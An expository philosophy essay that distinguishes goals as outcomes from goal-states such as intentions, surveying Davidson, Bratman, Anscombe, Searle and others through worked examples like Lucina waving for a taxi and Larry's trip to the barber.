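# What it means for an action to be directed at a goal: outcomes and the states that aim at them

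## The two meanings of "goal"

Philosophers and psychologists call an action goal-directed when it aims at an outcome rather than merely causing it. Most actions have many more outcomes than aims. *Motor Representation in Goal Ascription* (Sinigaglia and Butterfill, 2016) gives the example of Lucina, who is waving her arms in the street. Her waving may attract your attention, stop a taxi and exercise her body. At least one of these outcomes is a goal, and the others may be mere effects. You can't tell which is which from her movements alone, since waving at a taxi and waving to loosen a stiff shoulder can look alike. What makes one of these outcomes the goal?

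Sinigaglia and Butterfill point out that knowing Lucina's goal may be key to working out what she believes about the street and what she wants, and may show an onlooker how to help or exploit her. For example, telling her about the taxi rank around the corner helps if she wants a taxi, but not if she is exercising.

Writers on action use the word "goal" for two different things, which makes the question harder to discuss. Some mean an outcome, such as the taxi's stopping, and others mean a state of mind, such as Lucina's intention to stop a taxi.

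### Actions, outcomes and the states behind them

An action is something an agent does, as opposed to something that happens to the agent. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action starts from this contrast, using the example of Lucina, who acts when she waves but not when a passing car splashes her. The current entry counts ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird as acting, in a sense in which a fire does not. Within this wide class, it separates the things people do intentionally, such as making a phone call or knitting a sweater. The wide class is the right starting point here because nest-building seems to have a goal whether or not any ant intends anything.

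An outcome is anything that an action brings about or could bring about. The taxi's stopping is a possible outcome of Lucina's waving even when no taxi comes. In *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022) use "purposive action" to mean an action directed at one or more goals. They distinguish this from intentional action, which, on one approach they describe, also requires the agent to have reasons concerning those goals.

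In *What is Joint Action?*, a handout on how people act together, Butterfill distinguishes goals from goal-states. A goal is "an outcome to which actions are, or might be, directed," while a goal-state is an intention or other state of the agent that links the action to the goal. If Lucina intends to stop a taxi, the taxi's stopping is the goal and her intention is the goal-state.

An action and its goal must be linked by more than causation, because an action can cause an outcome without being directed at it. Butterfill's lecture notes *Pure Goal Ascription* give an example. Ayesha and Beatrice both intend to break an egg. Ayesha acts on her intention and breaks hers. Beatrice drops hers by accident on the way to the kitchen. The two events look similar and both end with a broken egg, but only Ayesha's action is directed at that outcome, because Beatrice's intention didn't produce the breakage.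 An observer could therefore register the action and the outcome in each case without registering what distinguishes them. An action can also fail, and then its goal is something it did not cause.

Goal-states such as intentions also have a content, which is what the state represents. The content is distinct from the state, much as what a sentence says is distinct from the ink on the page. Suppose that Lucina is in fact trying to get a taxi, and that she has no luck:

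| | Lucina's case |
| --- | --- |
| The state | Her intention to get a taxi to stop |
| Its content | That a taxi stops for her |
| The outcome aimed at | A taxi's stopping for her |
| What in fact happened | Every taxi drove past, you looked up, and her arms got some exercise |

The content of Lucina's intention is different from the outcome she aims at, though the two are easy to confuse because the same words describe both. The content is a feature of her intention and exists as soon as she forms the intention. The outcome, a taxi's stopping, would be an event in the road. No taxi stops this afternoon, but her waving was still directed at that outcome. If she gives up and walks home, her intention ends, but that does not change what she had been waving for.

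### Who uses the word for what

Psychologists commonly use "goal" to mean a mental state. Butterfill and Sinigaglia cite a 1996 review by Austin and Vancouver, *Goal Constructs in Psychology*, as an example. Noba's *Motives and Goals*, an online teaching text, defines a goal as the cognitive representation of a desired state, and gives stepping onto the surface of Mars as a clearly defined example of such a state. In this usage, an aspiring astronaut's goal already exists in her mind, whereas if "goal" means the outcome, her goal is an event that has not happened and may never happen.

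Not every psychologist accepts that having a goal means having a representation. *On Having a Goal* (Ramnerö and Törneke, 2014) considers the question from the standpoint of behaviour analysis, which explains what organisms do through their dealings with their environment. The article's subtitle presents "representations" and "behavior" as rival answers.

In the other usage, goals are outcomes. Butterfill and Sinigaglia's example is the 2016 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on action. They regard this as the everyday sense, the one people use when they talk about the goal of someone's struggles. That seems right for many sentences, though not for all. People speak of reaching a goal, and nobody has to reach a representation that she already has. But people also say that a goal kept someone going through a bad winter, and an outcome that has not yet occurred can't do that. Butterfill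 and Sinigaglia grant that both uses are coherent.

An argument can fail because it switches between these two meanings. For example, someone might argue that the leaf-cutter ant's cutting has a goal, that a goal is a mental representation of a desired state, and that the ant therefore has such a representation. The first premise is plausible if "goal" means an outcome, and the second is true by definition if "goal" means a state. No single meaning makes both premises acceptable without further evidence about ants, so the conclusion does not follow, though it may still be true.

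Readers may also confuse two nearly identical technical terms, one for a thing in the world and the other for a thing in the agent. Csibra and Gergely, psychologists who study how infants understand action, wrote in 1998 that a "goal state" can explain an action when the action is seen as the most justifiable available way to reach that state. Their goal state is a condition of the world, such as an object's being in a new place. In the lecture notes *The Teleological Stance*, Butterfill calls this odd terminology, because he uses "goal-state" for a representation in virtue of which the action is directed at its outcome.

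Computer scientists face this ambiguity too, because a program that reasons about agents needs an explicit category for goals. Many such programs follow the belief-desire-intention model, which derives from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning in the 1980s. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal vocabulary for the model. It classes beliefs, desires and intentions as mental states, but not goals, which it treats as descriptions of the states of affairs that agents seek. Zuppiroli and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Braubach and others, who define goals as motivational attitudes derived from desires.

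Their reason is that several agents can share a goal, agree on it or tell one another about it without sharing anyone's motivation, and each can then make its own plan for it. This is a good reason not to identify a goal with one agent's state, because my desire is not yours even when we want the same thing. It is less clear that this favours identifying goals with descriptions, because two agents can also direct their actions at the same outcome, and the argument gives no reason to prefer a description of the outcome to the outcome itself.

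In the formal part of this vocabulary, a goal is a description, and a description of a taxi stopping is different from the taxi stopping. In Lucina's case, a goal in this sense is closest to the content of her intention. Elsewhere in the paper, Zuppiroli and colleagues use the word for the outcome. They call goals desirable future states, meaning configurations of the world that agents aim to bring about. So even a paper that deliberately removes goals from the mind uses the word in two ways. This may be harmless for a database, where the description can stand in for the thing described. It matters more when someone asks whether a goal was achieved, because the description exists as soon as someone writes it down, whether or not the outcome occurs.

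One of their examples shows how an agent's beliefs, intentions and plans can change while the outcome the agent is pursuing stays the same. Mark is studying for a degree in computer science and believes that he has passed all his exams so far. When he learns that he has failed one, he gives up that belief, forms an intention to resit the exam and replaces his old plan with one that includes more study. Throughout, his actions remain directed at getting the degree.

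### What reserving the word for outcomes achieves

Sinigaglia and Butterfill use "goal" only for outcomes, never for intentions or other mental states, and "goal" has that meaning here too. The choice matters because it affects which hypotheses one can state without contradiction.

Goal ascription is the process of identifying an outcome as one at which an observed action is directed. Sinigaglia and Butterfill want to allow for the conjecture that some forms of goal ascription are more basic than the ascription of mental states, so that an infant might be able to ascribe goals before it can ascribe mental states. The conjecture would be incoherent if goals were mental states by definition, because ascribing a goal would then be ascribing a mental state. If a goal is an outcome, the conjecture makes sense and researchers can test it.

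Anyone who defines purposive action as action directed at a goal, and a goal as a state of the agent that causes the action, has likewise built a claim about causes into the definition. Butterfill and Sinigaglia call such a definition mechanistically committed. Their alternative leaves open which states, if any, cause the action, so it is compatible with intentions causing actions. Someone who holds that every purposive action comes from an intention can accept the outcome usage and argue for their view, which is better than making it true by definition.

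A drawback of using "goal" to mean an outcome is that a goal that never comes about cannot explain anything by causing it. "She did it because of her goal" is then shorthand for a longer explanation. Part of that explanation may involve a goal-state, which is a state that aims at the outcome.

### The goal of her action and her goal

A further ambiguity survives even when "goal" always means an outcome. Goals can belong to actions or to agents. Butterfill and Sinigaglia compare two sentences about a leaf-cutter ant, an insect that feeds cut leaves to the fungus it farms:

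- The goal of her action is to compost the leaf cuttings.
- Her goal is to compost the leaf cuttings.

Some readers take "the action has a goal" to be just a clumsy way of saying "the agent has a goal". Others think an action can have a goal that is not its agent's, and Butterfill and Sinigaglia mention two grounds for this view. One is that ants' actions plainly have goals, although ants are not the kind of creature that can have them. The other applies to people as well. Many philosophers think that some states are subpersonal: they belong to a part of a person, such as the visual system, and not to the person as a whole. Perhaps some actions are similarly subagential, with goals that are not the agent's.

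Butterfill and Sinigaglia define directedness as a relation between an action and an outcome so that they do not have to decide between these views. They add that one could adapt their account to agents. Their caution seems sensible. An observer who has established that the ant's cutting is directed at feeding the fungus has established something about the cutting. That feeding the fungus is the ant's goal may be a further claim, and someone could deny it without disputing any observation of what the ant does.

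An agent can also have a goal that her current action isn't directed at. Lucina may have the goal of learning Portuguese while she waves for a taxi or sleeps, but neither the waving nor the sleeping is directed at learning Portuguese. So you can't tell from a list of an agent's goals what the goal of her current action is.

An action can have more than one goal. Lucina waves so that a taxi will stop. If she wants it to stop so that she can get to the station, her waving is directed at both outcomes, the first as a means to the second. The goal of a series of actions also need not be the goal of each action in it. Butterfill and Sinigaglia imagine someone who maliciously blocks a drain by dropping a single cigarette butt into it every day. Blocking the drain is the goal of the whole series, but no single butt could block it. So the question "What is the goal?" has a definite answer only once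 it is clear whether it is about an action or an agent, and which action it is about.

Lucina's case raises two separate questions. The first is what about Lucina or her circumstances makes her waving directed at a taxi's stopping and not at exercise. The standard answer appeals to intention. The second is whether an observer who has identified this goal can infer that Lucina wants a taxi, that she believes taxis use this street, or that she intends anything at all.

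## How desires, means-end beliefs and intentions direct an action

Many philosophers of action would say that Lucina's intention makes a taxi's stopping the goal of her waving. In *Instrumental Action*, a set of notes for the course Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, Butterfill states this standard answer exactly: an action is directed at the outcome specified by the intention that caused it. Lucina's intention applies to her waving, rather than to something else she does this afternoon, because it caused the waving. The intention specifies a taxi's stopping, so that outcome is the goal and the exercise she gets is merely an effect.

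Butterfill assumes that such intentions result from desires and means-end beliefs. A means-end belief is a belief that doing one thing will or may bring about another.

### What each state contributes

Ayesha tilts a bottle of prosecco towards Zak's glass, and the prosecco goes all over his trousers. She says that the goal of her action was to fill his glass, not to soak him. If she is telling the truth, three states lie behind the pouring:

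- a desire that she fill Zak's glass
- a belief that if she pours, she will fill it
- an intention to pour in order to fill it

Suppose she has the belief without the desire. She still knows that pouring would fill the glass, much as she knows it would empty the bottle, but neither fact gives her a reason to pour. If she pours anyway, some other desire must explain it. Perhaps she wants to soak Zak's trousers and thinks pouring is a good way to do it. Her movements and the wet trousers could be the same, but the goal would be different.

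Suppose someone wants a full glass but doesn't believe that tilting the bottle will fill it, because she thinks the bottle is still corked. She tilts it to read the label, and the glass fills. She gets what she wanted, but by luck, because her tilting was directed at reading the label. The missing belief would have connected her desire for a full glass with this particular way of moving her arm.

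She could also have the desire and the belief and still not pour, because she is waiting for the toast. Similarly, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on action, someone can want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist will provide them, yet not go until she intends to. So it takes an intention, as well as the desire and the belief, to settle whether she will act. The intention also organises the pouring, since she has to open the bottle before she tilts it and stop when the glass is full.

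The intention is less obviously a third state, because "intention" might just be a name for the desire and the belief when they cause someone to act. Donald Davidson, whose work shaped most later discussion of the question, at first held this view and then gave it up.

### Davidson in 1963 and in 1978

Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) reprints the papers in which he defended each view. When the first of these papers appeared in 1963, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, they thought that the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not give the decision as a cause of the kneeling.

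Davidson argued that anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and believes that their action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles, a sense of duty and passing fancies. Someone can have a pro attitude towards an action without judging it worth doing, as when a man has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it worth drinking. Davidson called the attitude and the belief together the "primary reason" for the action, and he held that they cause it.

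Davidson argued that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. In the encyclopedia's example, Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes he can get both at Gus the Barber's, but he goes only for the haircut. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of his going, so something else must distinguish the reason he acted on. Davidson proposed that the desire for a haircut and its matching belief caused him to go, and that the other pair did not. Larry's trip is directed at a haircut and not at a soda, although he wants both and expects that he could get both there. Philosophers call the demand to explain this difference without appealing to causes "Davidson's Challenge".

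In 1963 Davidson thought that acting with an intention involves no mental state beyond a desire and a means-end belief. Suppose James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother. Davidson denied that the phrase "the intention with which James went to church" refers to any "entity, state, disposition, or event", although it looks like a description of something. The phrase allows us to redescribe James's going to church in terms of his reason for going, which consists of his attitude to pleasing his mother and his belief that churchgoing will please her. An attraction of this view is that it explains acting with an intention without any mysterious acts of will.

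People who intend to do something but never begin are a problem for the view that talk of an intention only redescribes an action. In *Intending* (1978), Davidson imagines someone who intends to build a squirrel house but may never have deliberated about it and may never pick up a hammer. Without an action, there is nothing to redescribe, so his intention must be a state of some sort. It would be odd if that state vanished when he started work. Davidson points out that someone writing the word "action" writes the "a" while intending to write the rest. Her attitude to the whole word need not have changed since the moment before she began.

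Davidson denies that intending to do something is believing that one will do it. A man who presses hard on his paper to make ten legible carbon copies may doubt that he is succeeding, but if he is, he is producing them intentionally. Reasons for intending also differ from reasons for believing. An approaching squall gives a sailor a reason to intend to reef the mainsail, but it is not in itself a reason to believe that he will.

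Intending also takes more than an ordinary desire. Someone who wants something sweet holds that eating a thing is desirable in so far as it is sweet, but a sweet thing may also be poisonous. Someone who intends to eat it has made what Davidson calls an all-out judgement, that eating it is desirable given everything else he believes. In 1978 Davidson held that intending simply is making such a judgement. Butterfill illustrates this change in Davidson's view in his lecture slides, *Actions, Intentions & Goals*. On the earlier view, a desire to nurture squirrels and a belief that a squirrel house will nurture them lead to the building of a squirrel house. On the 1978 view, they lead to the judgement that building one would be desirable, and this judgement is the intention.

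Davidson wrote in the introduction to the essays that he had expected intending to be simple to understand, but found it the hardest of the uses of "intention" to explain. James's churchgoing is directed at pleasing his mother on both Davidson's earlier and later views, but the two views differ on which states make this so.

### Bratman's case for a separate state

Michael Bratman agrees that intending is a state but denies that it is a judgement. In *Davidson's Theory of Intention*, first published in 1985, he argues that Davidson took too limited a view of the role of intentions and plans in practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do). For Davidson, such reasoning starts from desires and beliefs and may end in an intention. Bratman objects that, on this account, the intention contributes little to later reasoning.

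Butterfill's handout *Actions, Intentions and Goals* gives a version of Bratman's objection. You want to earn more money and believe that getting a new job would achieve this, so you judge it desirable to get one. You also want to take it easy today and believe that not getting a new job today would let you, so you judge it desirable not to get one today. These judgements are compatible, because you could get the job tomorrow. But suppose you make the second judgement about each day of your life. All your judgements might still be correct, since one more day's delay always brings some rest and may do little harm. The corresponding intentions can't all succeed, because if you don't get a new job on any day, you never get one. Since it can be rational to make all the judgements but is irrational to have all the intentions, the intentions are not the judgements.

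This argument relies on agglomeration, the norm that it is rational to hold several intentions at once only if it would be rational to hold a single intention that combines them. A single intention to get a new job, but not on any day, would be absurd. Desires do not have to meet this standard. Someone who wants both a better job and every day off has conflicting desires, which is common and not a mistake.

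I think Davidson could resist this version of the argument. As Butterfill sets it out, each judgement rests on one desire and may mean only that the action is desirable in one respect. Davidson does not identify intentions with judgements of that kind.

A second argument avoids this reply because it is about all-out judgements. Kieran Setiya explains it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). Suppose you can take one holiday, in Poughkeepsie or Daytona Beach, and find the two places equally attractive. If an all-out judgement ranks its object above every alternative, you can't make one in favour of either place, so you can't intend to go to either. Yet people choose between equally good options all the time. If an all-out judgement only ranks its object no lower than the alternatives, you can make one in favour of each, and you would then intend to take both holidays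 while knowing that you can take only one. Neither reading allows you to do the sensible thing and settle on Daytona Beach without thinking it better.

This is a serious difficulty for the 1978 view, though the view has defenders. Setiya reports Eugene Chislenko's suggestion that a person facing equal options can drift until one of them stands out. That may work for Buridan's ass, stuck between two identical bales of hay, because the donkey will eventually be nearer to one. Setiya objects that drifting won't work when the options are very different and a small improvement in one does not break the tie. Ulatowski's *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass* (2021) questions whether Bratman's own theory solves the problem.

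On Bratman's theory, an intention is an element of a plan, and it does several jobs that a desire or a judgement of value does not do:

- **Settling.** Once you intend to go to Daytona Beach, you stop deliberating about where to go. The intention has to resist reconsideration, because there is no point in booking a hotel if you expect to change your mind.
- **Consistency.** Your intentions should fit with one another and with what you believe. If you intend to be in Daytona Beach that week, you can't sensibly also intend to be at home for your sister's visit.
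- **Means-end reasoning.** The intention gives you further questions to answer, such as how long to stay and where. If you intend to go and believe that you must book a room to do so, it is irrational not to intend to book one. You can also put this right by giving up the trip.

These jobs help people with limited time and attention to coordinate what they do now with what they and others do later. Bratman first defended the norms by arguing that following them helps people, in the long run, to get what they rationally want. Setiya raises a dilemma for this defence. If the benefits of the habit of following the norms give you a reason to carry out each intention, a foolish decision can create a reason for acting on it. If they do not, you may have good reason to keep a habit of reasoning irrationally. Bratman later argued that consistency and coherence also matter because they make self-government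 possible. Other philosophers think there are no such requirements on intention, only reasons for and against acting.

The norms may also not apply to everything a person aims at. Bratman himself holds that someone can rationally try for two outcomes while knowing she can't have both, as in his example of a person playing two video games at once. He says a "guiding desire" rather than an intention may then control what she does. So even if he is right that intentions are distinct from desires and judgements, it does not follow that every goal is an intended outcome.

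Butterfill has a simpler reason for positing intentions. In slides also titled *Instrumental Action*, he describes Steve, who is buying bananas and chocolate in a supermarket and wants to leave as quickly as possible. Steve prefers chocolate, but he gets the bananas first. Since he acts against his stronger desire, Butterfill says, desire alone doesn't seem to explain his action. The example is not decisive, because Steve's desire to leave quickly, together with a belief about the shortest route, would lead him to get the bananas first. The argument from the norms is better, because it rests on something true of intentions but not of desires.

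### Three clauses and a useless remedy

Butterfill's slides list seven questions that divide philosophers of intention, including whether it is a mental state and whether it is a belief. He conjectures that there is a consistent theory for each of the 128 possible patterns of answers. He doesn't want an account of goals to wait for the right one, so he relies on what an intention does:

1. It represents an outcome.
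2. It coordinates the activities that make up the action.
3. It coordinates them in a way that would normally facilitate the occurrence of that outcome.

These clauses can also apply to states other than intentions. Butterfill's handout applies them to some motor representations, which are representations used to prepare and control movement.

Ayesha's case shows why the first two clauses aren't enough. Suppose she intends to fill Zak's glass and is also afraid of soaking his trousers. Her fear represents an outcome, wet trousers, and makes her pour more slowly, hold the bottle lower and steady her wrist. But it coordinates these movements in a way that would normally keep the trousers dry, so the third clause correctly rules out wet trousers as her goal.

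The third clause faces a problem when an agent is wrong about the means. Suppose Martin takes drops for a bad cough because he believes they cure coughs, but the drops are plain water. His intention represents his recovery and coordinates what he does. He walks to the shop, counts out ten drops and swallows them three times a day. He is plainly taking the drops in order to recover, but taking them does nothing to bring his recovery about. If the clause requires that his way of acting would normally help, his action doesn't meet it, and his recovery is not his goal. Butterfill's course notes instead require the intention to coordinate actions in a way that would normally increase the probability of the outcome, but taking water doesn't do that either.

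Martin has a goal beyond swallowing the drops. He would stop taking them if he learned that they were water, unless he had some other reason to go on. His brother knows that they are water and takes them to please their grandmother. Both men swallow the drops deliberately, but only Martin does so in order to get well.

The word "normally" may solve this problem, since the clause is perhaps about how intentions work in general and not about each action separately. Intentions usually help to bring about what they represent, because people's means-end beliefs are usually near enough to the truth. Martin's intention belongs to this generally useful kind, even though it doesn't help him. This reading fits Butterfill's notes, where he lists the clauses as features of intentions and then concludes that any action an intention causes is directed at the outcome intended. But it is hard to say which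 kind of intention is relevant. Intentions in general usually help, but intentions to cure a cough with these drops never do. If everyone in a village relied on useless remedies, their intentions to cure coughs would not normally help either, and only the widest kind, intentions in general, would give the right answer about them.

Another way out is to require only that the action would facilitate the outcome if the agent's means-end belief were true. Davidson's account of reasons already allows for this. One of his examples is a man who starts a war to end war. The war will not achieve this, but the man's aim still helps to explain why he started it. In his other example, a man who wants to fly to London, England, boards a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. His desire and his false belief explain why he boarded it, and we would not say that he was trying to get to Ontario.

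The second repair is the clearer one for Martin, but it applies only to agents with means-end beliefs. One attraction of the three clauses was that they might apply to states that guide action without such beliefs. I would therefore keep the third clause as a description of how goal-states ordinarily work, since it is false as a condition on every individual action.

### Intention as the order of the action

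The dispute so far has been about which inner states link an action to its goal. G. E. M. Anscombe rejects the assumption that intention is an inner cause of the action. In *Intention* (1957), she argues that looking inward does not help explain what intention is. She defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a question "Why?", but it does not give a reason for acting.

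In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down. If we keep asking why, the answers are that he is operating a pump, that he is pumping water into a house, and that he is poisoning the people who live there, since the water is poisoned. Each answer describes what he is doing more broadly, and the series runs from means to ends. Anscombe holds that his intention is found in this order, and that no separate mental event has to connect the pumping with the poisoning. But the order depends on how he understands what he is doing. If he answered that he didn't know he was pumping water, he would not be pumping it intentionally. Frey (2023) stresses that for Anscombe we can typically observe people's intentions in what they do, and can ask them when we are unsure.

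As Setiya reports, Michael Thompson holds that intending to do something is a way of being in progress towards doing it, not a static condition of the mind. Someone who is making an omelette checks the fridge, buys milk, melts butter and breaks eggs, and each of these is a phase of making it. We can explain why she is breaking eggs by saying either that she intends to make an omelette or that she is making one, and Thompson takes the second kind of explanation to be more basic. On his view, the egg-breaking gets its goal from the larger action it is part of.

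This view explains why we intend to *do* things. "I believe that it is raining" plainly expresses an attitude to a proposition, but "I intend to go home" is hard to rephrase as one. It also explains why intending involves commitment, because someone who intends to make an omelette is already on her way to making one.

Causalists, who hold that an action is intentional because of its mental causes, have several replies. One is Davidson's Challenge, which is to explain what makes an action directed at one goal when it could also have been directed at another. For example, Larry goes to Gus, who cuts hair and sells soda, to get a haircut, but the same trip could have been a phase of getting a soda. Some philosophers who reject causalism answer that the trip is for a haircut because Larry would have gone if Gus had sold no soda, but not if Gus had cut no hair. This test can fail, because if Larry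 couldn't have had a haircut, perhaps he would have gone for the soda instead. He would then have gone either way, even though he in fact went for the haircut.

Setiya thinks mistakes may be more telling. Suppose you intend to walk home by the shortest route and take a wrong turn. If you are no longer in the course of walking home by the shortest route, you intend something that you are not in progress towards doing, and Thompson's view is false. If you still are, you are in progress towards something that has become impossible, and it is hard to see what directs your steps at it except your intention.

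Some intentions also seem to involve no progress at all, such as an intention to blink at three o'clock tomorrow. Others don't correspond to any one action that could be under way. You may intend not to be hit by a car on the way home, or to have wine or dessert but not both.

Anscombe's followers can account for the wrong turn by appealing to her claim that when what a person does fails to match their understanding of what they are doing, "the mistake is in the performance". Your understanding of yourself as walking home by the shortest route sets the standard, and your turning left falls short of it. This seems to me a good answer, but it brings the two sides closer, since both now say that how you conceive of your walk helps determine its goal. They still disagree about whether this conception is a separate state that causes the walking or belongs to the walking itself.

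Causalists face a problem because an intention can cause a movement by accident, for instance by making the agent nervous. Davidson therefore required reasons to cause an action "in the right way", but he came to doubt that anyone could say what the right way is without circularity.

### Hunter on wanting

David Hunter makes a similar challenge to desire, the first state on Butterfill's list. In *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, he argues that wanting something is simply lacking something one needs. In this sense a dry wheel wants grease and a thirsty geranium wants water. A thing's needs depend on what it takes to be a good thing of its kind, and people have more complicated needs than wheels because they fall under more complicated kinds, such as parent or teacher. Hunter calls wanting a condition, like being tall, but denies that it is a mental state, a disposition to act, or a cause of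 what we do.

The obvious objection is that people want things they don't need, such as another scoop of ice cream. Hunter answers that everybody needs a little joy at times. He also accepts that people can be wrong about what they want. For example, Roberta thinks she needs more arsenic in her diet, so she thinks she wants arsenic, but she doesn't want it.

Hunter accepts that people act to get what they want. His example is Sarah, who eats a steak to get protein. She lacks protein and needs it, but this alone would not make her eat the steak, since she could lack protein without knowing it. She eats because she knows that she wants protein and that steak contains it. So on his account, a want gives Sarah no reason she can act on until she knows or believes that she has that want. If Roberta takes arsenic to improve her health, her action is directed at getting arsenic, although on Hunter's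 view she doesn't want any. A causalist could accept all this about the word "want" and replace the desire with the belief that one wants something.

Hunter would object to this too, because he denies that beliefs are causes. *The Nature of Believing* argues that philosophers wrongly treat a belief as an object inside a person. If Ingrid owns twenty books, we can count her books, but it makes little sense to ask how many ownings she has. Similarly, we can count the things Jones believes but not her believings of them. For Hunter, to believe something is to be in a position to act, think and feel in the light of a possibility.

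The point about counting seems right, but it does not show that beliefs have no effects. We can't count a man's tallnesses either, yet he may have hit his head on the door frame because he is tall. Hunter agrees that some qualities make a causal difference, but says that believing isn't one of them. On his view, believing makes a difference to the reasons a person has for using abilities she already has. Hunter still has to explain Larry's trip to the barber. Larry knows that he wants a haircut and that he wants a soda, so he could act in the light of either desire, but he goes in the light of only one.

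## Why the content of an intention can differ from the outcome aimed at

An intention sometimes specifies exactly the outcome aimed at. Ayesha intends to fill Zak's glass, and her pouring is directed at a full glass, so anyone who knows what she intends knows her goal. But an intention can also represent more or less than the outcome aimed at, and people may sometimes aim at outcomes they don't intend at all.

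### What it takes to satisfy an intention

John Searle explains what a mental state represents by asking what would have to happen for the state to be satisfied. In *Intention and action* (1983), a chapter of his book *Intentionality*, he starts by saying that a belief is satisfied if the state of affairs it represents obtains, a desire if the state of affairs it represents comes about, and an intention if the agent performs the action it represents. He calls these requirements conditions of satisfaction. Pacherie (2000), in *The content of intentions*, notes that Searle means the requirements themselves, not the things that meet them. So Lucina's intention to stop a taxi has a condition of satisfaction even if no taxi stops.

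Searle thinks the simple pattern counts too many things as intentional actions. One of his examples, which Zaibert discusses in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, is a person who intends to weigh 160 pounds by Christmas and succeeds. It would be wrong to say that he has performed the intentional action of weighing 160 pounds. His actions were skipping dessert and going running, and he reached that weight as a result.

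To be satisfied, an intention must also play a part in bringing about what is intended, as Beatrice's accident with the egg shows. If she wanted the egg to be broken, the accident satisfied that desire, which requires only that the egg be broken, however that happens. Her intention to break it was not satisfied, because it played no part in the breakage. Searle accounts for this by including the intention's causal role in its content. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of course notes on his theory, gives the content of an intention to raise one's arm: that I raise my arm, and that this intention causes me to raise it. Beatrice's intention likewise represents both her breaking an egg and its own role in causing her to break it.

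On this view, the content of an intention always includes more than the outcome. A cat could bring about a broken egg, but it could not satisfy Beatrice's intention.

Searle also thinks that one action can involve two intentions with different contents. An agent forms a prior intention before she acts, and it represents the whole action. An intention in action guides the movement while it is under way, and its object is only the movement. Someone who suddenly gets up and paces while thinking about a problem has no prior intention to pace, but on Searle's account she has an intention in action. When someone decides to raise her arm and then raises it, she has both intentions, and they concern the same outcome even though their contents differ.

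Pacherie reports that David Armstrong, Tyler Burge and John McDowell all objected to this account of content. They agree that an intention must cause the action to be satisfied, but deny that the intention represents this requirement, because that would give ordinary agents implausibly sophisticated thoughts. A toddler reaching for a spoon would have to represent her own intention and its effects. Searle replies that his formula is a theorist's description of the content, and that the toddler need not have the concepts in it. Pacherie accepts the distinction but thinks Searle's case would be more convincing if he could explain how an intention represents its own causal role. Without such an explanation, the critics' view accounts for Beatrice's egg as well as Searle's does, because an intention may have to cause the action to count as carried out, whether or not it represents this requirement.

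Self-reference also isn't enough to identify the right sort of causing. In an example from Setiya, someone intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention causes the shaking, but he doesn't shake intentionally. Searle can reply that a prior intention represents a whole action, which includes an intention in action, and that no intention in action produced the nervous shaking. This reply adds still more to the intention's content, so the content differs even more from the outcome aimed at.

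### Something to do

Searle's formula treats the content of an intention as something that can be the case. On a rival view, defended by Annette Baier and Michael Thompson, what someone intends is something to do. Setiya tries out three ways of turning "I intend to go home" into an attitude to a state of affairs:

- "I intend that I will be going home" suggests that I don't mind whether I get there.
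- "I intend that I will have got home" suggests that I don't mind whether I get there by my own efforts.
- "I intend that I go home" describes a general practice of going home, not tonight's journey.

Reports that do mention a state of affairs are easier to convert into reports of an intended action. "I intend that the house be clean by Friday" means that I intend to bring this about.

Thompson takes this as evidence for his view that intending is being in progress towards doing something, but someone who thinks that intentions are mental states can explain it too. If an intention guides what it represents, it has to represent something that an agent can guide, such as a journey. Others reject the evidence and offer a better paraphrase: I intend that I will get home by going home.

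A related dispute is about what an agent can intend. Carlos Núñez takes a list of proposed limits from Bratman: people might be able to intend only their own actions, only what they believe they can control, or only what they believe their intending settles. Any of these limits would explain why a farmer can want rain tomorrow but can't intend it.

If the object of an intention is something to do, then the object of Ayesha's intention is filling Zak's glass, and the glass being full is the result of that action. Suppose Zak fills the glass himself while Ayesha is looking for the corkscrew. The glass is now full, as she wanted, so her intention no longer has a purpose, but she has not carried it out.

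In this case the difference matters little, because anyone who knows that Ayesha intends to fill the glass can work out that her goal is a full glass. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, allow for the difference when they state the standard view. On this view, an action is directed at an outcome if it is appropriately related to an intention that represents "this outcome or some related outcome". How much "some related outcome" has to cover depends on how much an intention's content can differ from the outcome aimed at.

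### Four cases

The first case is a failed attempt. Pacherie recalls a patient described by William James who has no feeling in one arm. He is asked to close his eyes and raise the arm, which someone holds down without his knowing. When he opens his eyes, he is surprised to find that it hasn't moved.

The next case is a desire that the agent never acts on. In an example of Davidson's, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens.

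An intention can be less specific than the agent's aim. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) gives the example of a skilled basketball player who intends to take a jump shot. He knows that he has to stop on his left foot to take it, but he doesn't need to plan this part.

In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic. He mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin, mixes it with tonic and, let us suppose, drinks some.

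| | What the state represents | What the action is directed at | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient | Intention: his raising his arm | His arm's going up | His arm stays down |
| Climber | Desire: his being rid of the weight | Nothing, since his grip gives way through nerves | He is rid of the weight |
| Player | Intention: his taking a jump shot | Taking the shot, and stopping on his left foot to take it | He stops on his left foot and shoots |
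| Drinker | Intention: his drinking a gin and tonic | Drinking a gin and tonic, and drinking what is in the glass as a means | He drinks petrol and tonic |

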